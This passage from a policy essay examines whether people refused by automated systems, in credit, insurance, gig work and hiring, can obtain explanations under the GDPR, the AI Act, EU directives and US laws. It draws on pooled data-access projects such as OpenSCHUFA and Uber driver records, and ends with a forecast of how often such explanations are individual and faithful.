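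Amsterdam's airport, Schiphol, sent four of the requesters the same letter, which said the airport held no personal data on them. One had asked about a particular flight, and another had asked about the airport's Wi-Fi tracking and supplied their phone's identifier. An earlier Dutch study had judged a single letter from Schiphol rather good, partly because it named other organisations at the airport that might hold data. Only comparing the four letters showed that Schiphol had sent a standard text that ignored what the requesters had asked.

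The letter may still have been true. When the researchers wrote again, Schiphol said that it deletes boarding pass and luggage data a few days after a flight, and that it cannot trace its Wi-Fi data to individuals. The researchers had established how the airport handled requests, but they still had to rely on the airport's own account of what data it held.

They drew a stronger inference about local government by comparing replies from two cities. The Hague sent 16 pages of data labels from two databases, while Amsterdam said it kept personal data in many systems and invited the requester to come in and narrow the request. Dutch municipalities do much the same work, so The Hague probably held more data than it listed.

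One participant could have obtained one of the study's best results without a group. The Dutch employee insurance agency told her that it used none of her data. She replied that, according to its website, it recorded every employee's income history, and the agency then sent many pages of her records.

The standard letter did not ask about the logic of automated decisions, although Dutch law already gave people a right to that information. We have to look to credit scores and drivers' pay for evidence on whether pooling responses can reveal how a system decides.

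### Three thousand credit reports

In 2018 the credit agency SCHUFA still kept its formula secret. That year two non-profit groups, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, asked Germans to request their free SCHUFA reports and upload them. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* explains that donors could also add their age, gender, income, postcode and how often they had moved, so that analysts could look for discrimination. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA and more than 3,000 donated reports. Journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the donated reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*.

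The reports contained people's scores and some of the records SCHUFA held on them. SCHUFA also answered the journalists' questions extensively but forbade them to quote or summarise the answers. The journalists had to infer the rest. They found that SCHUFA rated some people as risky although it had no negative information on them. SCHUFA had at most three data points on almost a quarter of the donors. Older people, women and people who moved less often tended to score better, as CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) reports.

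They also found that SCHUFA was using several versions of its score at once. In one case, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent, so a person's chances could depend on which version a bank had bought. Anyone could have seen several scores in their own report, but they could not have told whether the gap was a one-off mistake.

The data do not support the Open Knowledge Foundation's conclusion that a procedure that gives bad scores to people without debts or defaults is "broken". A credit score is a forecast, and some people with clean records will later fail to pay. To test the forecast, the analysts needed to know who repaid, and the reports did not include that information. The foundation also said that it could not determine how age and gender entered the score. SCHUFA might have counted them directly or used facts correlated with them, such as a short credit history.

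Jürgen Taeger defended SCHUFA in the University of Oldenburg's *Kenne kein anderes Land mit so strengem Datenschutz*. He said people can already see their score and the data behind it. He also said data protection authorities have seen the formula and asked others, including the Federal Statistical Office, to examine it. Such a check can show that the method is statistically sound, but it doesn't tell someone with a clean record why their score is low.

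### What 258 Uber drivers could see

Worker Info Exchange, a London non-profit, makes access requests on behalf of people who work through apps. It filed more than 500 requests with seven companies, including Uber, Deliveroo and Bolt, according to Privacy International's *Managed by Bots*. Some companies withheld data, and the group could not find out how they calculated the scores that gave some drivers priority for work. It called the explanations that firms gave "incomplete, inconsistent, and unreliable", according to Carey (2021) in *Report calls for transparency on gig economy algorithms*.

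Deliveroo dismissed one courier for taking too long on journeys. Worker Info Exchange found three flagged rides in the courier's data and inferred that they had triggered the dismissal. On one of those rides, the courier had reached the restaurant within seconds, which Deliveroo's human reviewer had missed. One courier's file was enough to reveal that mistake, but to establish that three flags generally lead to dismissal, the group would need the files of many couriers, including some with three flags who kept their jobs.

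The largest project compared drivers' pay before and after Uber changed its pricing. Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, under which its software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid, but it still included those fares in its replies to access requests. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), based on two years of work with Worker Info Exchange, analysed the replies to 258 drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

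Uber had said its cut was stable at 25%. The mean was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share rose with the fare, as in the invented example. This helps explain how the amount Uber kept per hour of a driver's work rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, while its average percentage did not change. These amounts are apparently not adjusted for inflation, so the real increase was probably smaller.

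A driver with a spreadsheet and records of a few thousand trips could have worked out their own split, but comparing drivers required data from many of them. Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before the change and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Their average pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Any one of the 93 might have blamed the drop on bad luck or their own choice of hours.

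Binns and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the model scored 0.84 for 2022, −54 for 2023 and 0.89 for 2024. They interpreted the 2023 score as a sign that drivers' knowledge of which trips pay well had suddenly become of little use. The score is weaker evidence than the pay figures, because a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a complete break from earlier pay patterns. Uber had also changed the meaning of a data field in 2022, so the low score may partly reflect a change in the records.

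The study does not show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The study also cannot explain why some drivers gained. These drivers tended to accept more of the jobs Uber offered, but it is still unknown whether the software rewards this.

Workers can sometimes pool their records without making a legal request. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) gathered records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers this way. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

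### When the company's own account says more

In the Uber and SCHUFA projects, people learned more from records than from explanations. This is not a general rule, because at Schiphol the researchers learned by comparing letters that contained no data.

Before February 2022, Uber explained how it divided fares in one sentence about commission, and every commission charge in the drivers' records matched the published rate. A new driver who read that sentence knew more about how Uber divided a fare than 1.5 million trips reveal about the present system. Readers can also learn more about SCHUFA's scoring from the points table it published in 2026 than from the donated reports, though the table describes a new and much simpler score.

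Sometimes neither a company's replies nor requesters' pooled records are enough to explain its decisions. An employment tribunal found that Bolt used a driver score to give higher-scoring drivers priority for work. Worker Info Exchange says that Bolt had not included this score in any of its replies. Pooled records might have shown that some drivers got more jobs than others, but not that the score was the reason.

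Raw data can also need explaining. A typical reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, and Binns and colleagues used Uber's guide to work out what the fields meant. They checked their interpretation against drivers' weekly earnings reports.

### Volunteers, changing files and refused requests

The 258 drivers are a tiny part of Uber's roughly 100,000 in the UK, and they had all signed up with a group that campaigns against such companies, which people with a grievance are more likely to do. Germans with puzzling credit scores had the most reason to donate their reports, so the share of donors with bad scores is a poor guide to the share in the whole country. Comparisons within one person's records are more reliable, because a driver's grievance does not change what Uber paid them in 2022 and 2023, and a donor's suspicion does not create a gap between two versions of their score.

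Companies can also change what they send. For a year from February 2022, the "original fare" in Uber's files was apparently not what the passenger paid, so Binns and colleagues could not calculate Uber's cut for the year just before dynamic pricing. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA removed information from its free reports, including the scores under different versions. The organisers of OpenSCHUFA could not use the later reports and had to drop a plan to recruit groups that were missing from their data.

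Some companies resist requests that come through an organisation. Worker Info Exchange (2022) told the European Data Protection Board that most platforms refused to accept its signed mandates from workers, and that Uber contacted the workers directly, which the group considered intimidation. Companies do have to check that anyone requesting another person's data is authorised to act for them. But Uber and Ola also argued in court that pooling data in this way abused the right of access. The Amsterdam court rejected this argument, according to the drivers' union ADCU in its statement *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

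Pooling requests takes some of the work off individuals, as Edwards and Veale would want, but only if an organisation has the staff and money to take it on. About nine in ten people who asked SCHUFA for a report through the campaign never uploaded it. The report came by post weeks later, and they had to photograph it. The organisers could not remind them because, to protect their privacy, they had not collected email addresses. Worker Info Exchange needed lawyers and complaints to regulators to get many of its replies. Organisations that receive requests bear a burden too, and some told Mahieu and colleagues that earlier campaigns had felt almost like an attack meant to overload them. Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier (2021), in *Amplifying Privacy*, propose delegating requests so that researchers need not guide every participant through the process.

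Proposed amendments to the GDPR could add to these difficulties. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined for the European Trade Union Institute how four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims might have gone under the amendments. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports their conclusion that employers would have broader grounds to resist requests, for instance by arguing that a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have to write narrower requests or hire a lawyer to get records their employer already holds. Uber could also more easily defend its automated fraud checks as necessary, even if a person could have made the decisions.

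This is a legal thought experiment from an institute that takes a side in the dispute. It does not test how employers respond, and courts might read the amendments more narrowly. But pooled requests look particularly vulnerable, because their organisers openly want to compare pay or build a case. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* also predicts that employers will gain more room to refuse collective requests that unions support.

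### Which decisions pooling can explain

Pooled records can substitute for an explanation when a company repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and records both the circumstances and the result, and when the people affected want to know how it treats them as a group. Decisions about pay and prices fit these conditions well. For example, drivers who want to negotiate over Uber's cut need to know how large it is and on which trips it rises, but they don't need the formula used to calculate it.

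Pooling data is even more reliable for checking compliance with a known rule. *GDPoweR* (Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer, 2025) reports that, in a project across five European countries, data donated by delivery workers and drivers helped to monitor parts of collective agreements. If an agreement sets a minimum rate, the analyst only has to check whether the payments meet it. The workers in the project still found the platforms' key decisions opaque and could only speculate about which factors mattered.

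Refused loans are much harder for a group to investigate. Each applicant usually has one decision rather than thousands, and refused applicants do not know one another. If only a tenth of those who ask share the reply, as with SCHUFA, a group needs 3,000 requests to collect 300 letters, most of which would probably list factors without values. Even if the group found that people who move frequently get lower scores, an applicant who has moved twice still could not tell whether the moves or a mistaken debt entry led to the refusal, and those call for different challenges. The applicant needs an individual explanation, though they would know from the group's finding to ask how much the moves counted.

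## Will the newer explanation laws avoid the same failures?

The newer laws should avoid the failures that come from the GDPR's wording. Several cover decisions even when an employee approves them, and some require the company to give reasons without a request. They do much less to ensure that companies reply, and none gives the recipient a practical way to check whether an explanation is true.

Most of these laws are too new to have a track record. The EU's consumer credit rules began to apply on 20 November 2026, its member states had until 2 December to adopt the rules on platform work, and the main duties under the Colorado and California laws start on 1 January 2027. For now, the best evidence comes from the texts of the new laws and from two American laws that have been in force for longer.

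### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains the broadest of the new rights. Article 86 lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance. The list does not include home insurance, which most audits of explanation requests have tested.

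The duty to explain covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the system's output. A bank would therefore have to explain a refusal even if a loan officer read the file and could have overruled the score, whereas it might not have to under the narrow reading of the GDPR.

The date from which people can use Article 86 is unclear. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. Six days earlier, amendments came into force under Regulation 2026/1744, summarised by the law firm Cooley. They postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so, read literally, the Act has allowed people to use it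 since 2 August 2026.

A bank could reasonably respond that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed Section 1, which contains the rule for classifying them. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The applicant's reading fits the wording better, but a court might well side with the bank, because it makes little sense to apply a right before the classification it relies on.

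Many existing systems may stay outside the law even after December 2027. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the rules start, unless their design is significantly changed, and SRD Rechtsanwälte note that this cut-off has also moved to the new deadline. A bank could install a scoring model before the deadline and keep it exempt for years by leaving its design alone.

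People also need to know that an AI system was involved before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell them, but it is in the postponed part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists it among the rights given fixed new dates in the May 2026 deal. For another year, an applicant may have a right to an explanation without the organisation having to disclose that it used an AI system.

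The penalty for violating Article 86 is also uncertain. An online guide, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, puts the maximum at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. That seems to be a mistake, because the Act's list of duties that carry this fine does not include Article 86. The amount therefore probably depends on each country's law.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps. For example, a bank employee might refuse a mortgage after seriously considering a computer's score. The new consumer credit rules do not cover this case, and the GDPR's duty may not either.

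### Consumer loans and platform work

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies to most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, including credit cards, but not to mortgages. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of an applicant's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their view and have the lender review the decision. When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

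An employee's approval does not exempt the lender, because the assessment still involves automated processing. The lender must also explain the individual applicant's assessment, so a general description of scoring should not be enough. The directive is less helpful if the lender bought the score from an agency, because the duty falls on the lender, which may not know how the agency calculated it, as in the SCHUFA case. The lender can require the agency to supply the reasons as part of their contract, and the applicant can still send the agency a request under the GDPR.

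The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives drivers and couriers a right to an explanation of any decision "taken or supported by" an automated system. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The platform must also provide a contact person with the authority to discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

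Another article requires that a human make any decision to suspend or close an account. Under the narrow reading of the GDPR, that requirement alone could have removed the duty to explain the decision. The words "or supported by" prevent this.

Platforms must also disclose the main parameters of their systems and how much each one counts, which none of the 26 insurers did in full. Workers' representatives can get help from an expert, and larger platforms have to pay for one. This may be the best way in any of these laws to check whether an explanation is true, since an expert who works for many drivers can compare the stated parameters with what happened to those drivers. Data protection authorities enforce these articles and can fine platforms up to the GDPR's maximum.

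Both laws are directives, so each country has to turn them into national law. People in countries that do so late or badly will have less to rely on.

### Colorado and California

In 2024, Colorado passed a general law on the use of AI in important decisions. It would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and how the AI system had contributed. The state postponed the law and in 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions such as those on loans, jobs and housing. After an unfavourable outcome, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review.

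A description of the technology's role may tell people less than the reasons for the decision would. A company could write, "Our software scored your application and we took the score into account," which describes the role but gives the applicant nothing to contest. How much people learn will depend largely on how strictly the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, treats statements like this.

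California's privacy agency, by contrast, requires individual explanations. From 1 January 2027, companies that use automated technology for significant decisions must, on request, explain its logic clearly enough for people to understand how it processed their data and produced a result about them. They must also explain how they used the result. In some respects, this is more than the GDPR clearly requires.

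But the California rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A company falls outside them if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is stricter than accepting any signature, but an outsider would have as much trouble checking whether a company meets it as auditors have checking insurers' denials. The California privacy act also exempts personal data that financial institutions handle under a federal banking law, so many refused borrowers will have to rely on federal credit law instead.

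### What American lenders have to tell people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A lender normally has 30 days to decide on a complete application and notify the applicant. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. The duty applies whether software, a loan officer or both made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by arguing that a human was involved.

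The regulation that implements the act requires lenders to give the "principal reason(s)". They can't answer that the applicant did not meet their internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low, both of which would have been familiar answers to the European auditors. According to the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders must also keep the application and the information they used for 25 months, a requirement that would have helped the Spaniard whose data CaixaBank Payments had deleted.

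The notices can still give little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". That resembles the Swedish insurer's list, but every factor in the American notice is supposed to have hurt this particular applicant, whereas the insurer listed factors that it considers for everybody.

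Lenders also have some choice over which reasons count as principal. Under the commentary, they can use several methods, including two that compare the applicant's points with an average. Suppose an applicant falls short of the pass mark and the lender states one reason.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
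| Income | 34 | 40 | 6 | 35 | 1 |
| Time at address | 5 | 20 | **15** | 10 | 5 |
| Recent loan applications | 8 | 18 | 10 | 17 | **9** |

The main reason is time at the address under the first comparison and recent loan applications under the second. Both notices would be lawful and true to this simple points table. The lender could list all three factors here, but with a model that uses hundreds, it would have far more choice about which reasons to give.

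Lenders send many of these notices, but little public evidence shows how good they are. No published audit seems to have graded a large random sample. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises large lenders, reported that its examiners had found credit card lenders who had not properly checked how they selected reasons from complex models. These lenders apparently could not be sure that their letters were right, and the CFPB told them to test and document their methods. Examiners look where they expect problems, so the finding doesn't show how common the fault is.

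In a 2022 study, the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested software that lenders can use to select the reasons they give for refusing credit. Some tools could reliably identify facts that drove a credit model's refusals, but the tools varied and none was best for every purpose. A lender can therefore give reasonably accurate reasons even when its model is complex, but an applicant cannot tell whether the lender chose its tool carefully.

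In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published guidance saying that lenders could not use a complex model as an excuse for vague or inaccurate reasons. The 2023 guidance added that lenders could not just tick the nearest item on a sample form if it didn't reflect the real reason. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both documents, along with more than 60 others. The act and the regulation did not change, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have the regulator's clear statement that this applies to models nobody can interpret, and they may be less afraid of being caught.

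### The laws side by side

The table compares the laws on the points where audits and disputes revealed problems. The bodies in the column on checking can investigate or decide a dispute, usually after someone complains, but none has to verify letters routinely.

| Law | Must the person ask? | Is human sign-off a way out? | Who must explain? | Individual explanation? | Who can check its truth? | Penalty |
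|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Often, on the narrow reading | The controller, including a credit agency if lenders draw strongly on its score | Yes, since the 2025 ruling | Data protection authority or court | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | The organisation using the system, though its maker may know more | Yes, the main elements of the decision | Market surveillance authority or court | Probably set by each country |
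| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, but the lender must mention the right | No | The lender, even for a score it bought | Yes | National credit supervisor or court | Set by each country |
| Platform Work Directive | Not for suspensions and similar decisions | No | The platform | Yes | Data protection authority or court, with help from workers' experts | Up to the GDPR's maximum |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, after an unfavourable outcome | Not if the technology materially influenced the decision | The company using the technology | Partly, the technology's role | Attorney general | State consumer-protection penalties |
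| California's rules | Yes | Yes, if the human's role is real | The company using the technology | Yes | Privacy agency or attorney general | Up to about $8,000 per intentional violation |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Usually not | No | The lender | Yes, the principal reasons | Federal agencies or court | Damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case |

The American act does well in this comparison despite its age, and a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers credit scores that lenders buy from other companies. A lender that refuses someone because of such a score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, which the scoring company normally supplies with the score. The gap that concerned the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case therefore hardly arises.

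### A duty that few employers visibly met

New York City has tried making companies disclose information without a request. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank job candidates. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The law does not require employers to explain individual decisions, but their compliance shows whether companies will publish information merely because a law requires it.

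For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one in twenty employers had visibly published an audit.

That figure is not a compliance rate, because some of the 391 employers surely used no such software and others may have used it in ways the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city defined this narrowly, so the software's output must, for instance, outweigh every other factor or overrule a person. Employers decide for themselves whether their use qualifies and don't have to publish their reasoning. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the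 law.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls about the law.

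Complaints are few because candidates who get no notice don't know that software was involved. Colorado's law has the same weakness, since a company that wrongly decides its technology didn't materially influence a decision won't send a notice. Refused borrowers are in a better position because they at least know they were turned down.

### The Digital Omnibus could weaken the older right

As these laws are introduced, the EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission presents the Omnibus as simplification and estimates that the whole package could save up to five billion euros in administrative costs by 2029, as Turki reports. More than 100 civil society organisations have called the Omnibus a covert attempt to dismantle digital protections.

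The Commission wants to let controllers refuse or charge for an access request if the person "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data" (quoted by Mondaq). Controllers would only have to prove the abuse to a "reasonable level". A recital adds that people should be as specific as possible, and that overly broad, undifferentiated requests count as excessive. The standard letter in most access audits fits that description quite well, and so might a request from an ordinary customer who can't be specific because they don't know what a company holds.

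Mondaq considers the practical effect of the change speculative, because a request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive and the examples of abuse are fairly extreme. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that companies would use claims of abuse to refuse or delay requests. The change would matter more for companies that reply because their lawyers tell them they must than for those that already ignore requests.

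The Commission also proposes to loosen Article 22's exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, it can count against a company relying on this exception if a human could make the decision equally effectively. Under the proposal, it no longer would. EDRi says the new Article 22 would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions, and expects automation to become the default in credit and employment.

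Unlike the limits on access, this could help people get explanations. If a bank can openly automate its refusals, it has less reason to keep an employee in the process for appearances, and it cannot then deny that the decision was automated. Software might refuse more people, and more of them would be entitled to know why. But a bank that wants to avoid explaining would still have a reason to keep the employee.

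The member states' governments have pulled back from parts of this. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its recitals retain the Commission's point about contracts, so a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

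The June draft's recitals on access requests remove the test about purposes, the lower standard of proof and the sentence about broad requests. The controller would have to demonstrate an abusive intention, much as the Court of Justice ruled in the optician's case. Examples of abuse include sending large numbers of similar requests solely to cause harm, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. These changes would probably protect researchers' standard letters.

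Companies could still use one of the draft's examples of an abusive request against people like the Uber drivers. The example is a request made with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". Drivers who want evidence for a lawsuit are hardly trying to do that, but the company they are suing might claim that they are.

The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Some of the June wording may have changed before that vote. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focuses on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, so access requests were evidently not central to the dispute. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, due in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have proposed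 more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). EU leaders had wanted every pending package of this kind agreed by the end of 2026, but that will not happen. The existing GDPR applies until the institutions agree.

### A forecast in five links

Someone refused by an AI decision gets a useful explanation only if they ask for one, the organisation replies, and the reply addresses the logic of the decision, deals with their own case, and is true. The chance of all five happening is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

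| Link | Range from the audits | Among the 26 insurers | Legal feature that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asks | No data on refused people | All asked, for the study | Reasons sent without a request |
| The organisation replies | 57–92% | 24 of 26 | Deadlines and credible fines; the omnibus could lower it |
| The reply addresses the logic | 18–88% | 21 of 24 | Covering decisions that a human signs off |
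| It is tied to the person | 3–29% | 2 of 21 | A duty to explain this assessment or state the principal reasons |
| It is faithful | No data | Not checked | Records, inspection and simple scoring rules |

The range for replies runs from the reply rate of California's data brokers to that of the insurers. For the logic, the low figure is the share of replies that Wulf and Seizov judged to address the use of AI fully, and the high figure is the share of insurers' replies that named at least one factor. The range for the fourth link is the 95% interval around the share of insurers that disclosed actual amounts, which only two did. Somewhat looser criteria would add about one insurer, and the resulting share would still fall within that interval.

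Among people who ask, multiplying the rates for the three links with data gives a range from 0.3% (0.57 × 0.18 × 0.03) to 23% (0.92 × 0.88 × 0.29). The extremes are unlikely, because they combine the worst or best results of different studies. For the insurers alone, the figure is 2 in 26, or about 8%. Those requests came from customers asking about a price, and replies to refused applicants could be better or worse.

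Suppose software refuses 1,000 people and 10% of them ask why. The 10% is a guess. It is close to the share of people in Wulf and Seizov's survey who had ever made a GDPR request, though people who have been refused have more reason to ask. At the insurers' rates, 92 of the 100 who ask would get a reply, 81 would learn at least one factor, and 8 would get an explanation tied to their own case.

If the law made companies send the same letters to everyone, 77 of the 1,000 people would get an individual explanation instead of eight. If people still had to ask, but the law raised the share of letters addressing the logic that explain the individual decision from about 10% to 50%, 40 would get one. With both changes, about 400 would. The 50% is an invented figure, but the comparison suggests why the American act combines the two features, and why a better-worded right will help few people if they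 still have to invoke it.

An automatic duty to send everyone reasons helps only if someone notices when a company fails to, as New York's experience shows. If companies complied at the New York rate of 18 in 391, 46 of the 1,000 people would get a letter of any kind, fewer than the 92 who get a reply today by asking.

Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a reasonable guess is that by 2028, 14–41% of people who ask a lender for an explanation will get one tied to their own case. This assumes that 85–92% of lenders reply, that 80–90% of the replies address the logic, and that 20–50% of those explain the person's own case. The first two ranges are close to insurers' current rates. The third is a judgement about how much clearer wording will change the letters, and the slow response to the GDPR suggests the lower half is more likely. Article 86 will probably add little before December 2027.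 Suspended platform workers should do better than borrowers because they don't have to ask, but platforms have fought such disclosures harder than most companies.

None of these figures account for whether the reasons given are true. If 400 people in 1,000 received individual reasons and a fifth of those reasons were false, 80 people would be misled about their own case, which is ten times the number who now get any individual explanation.
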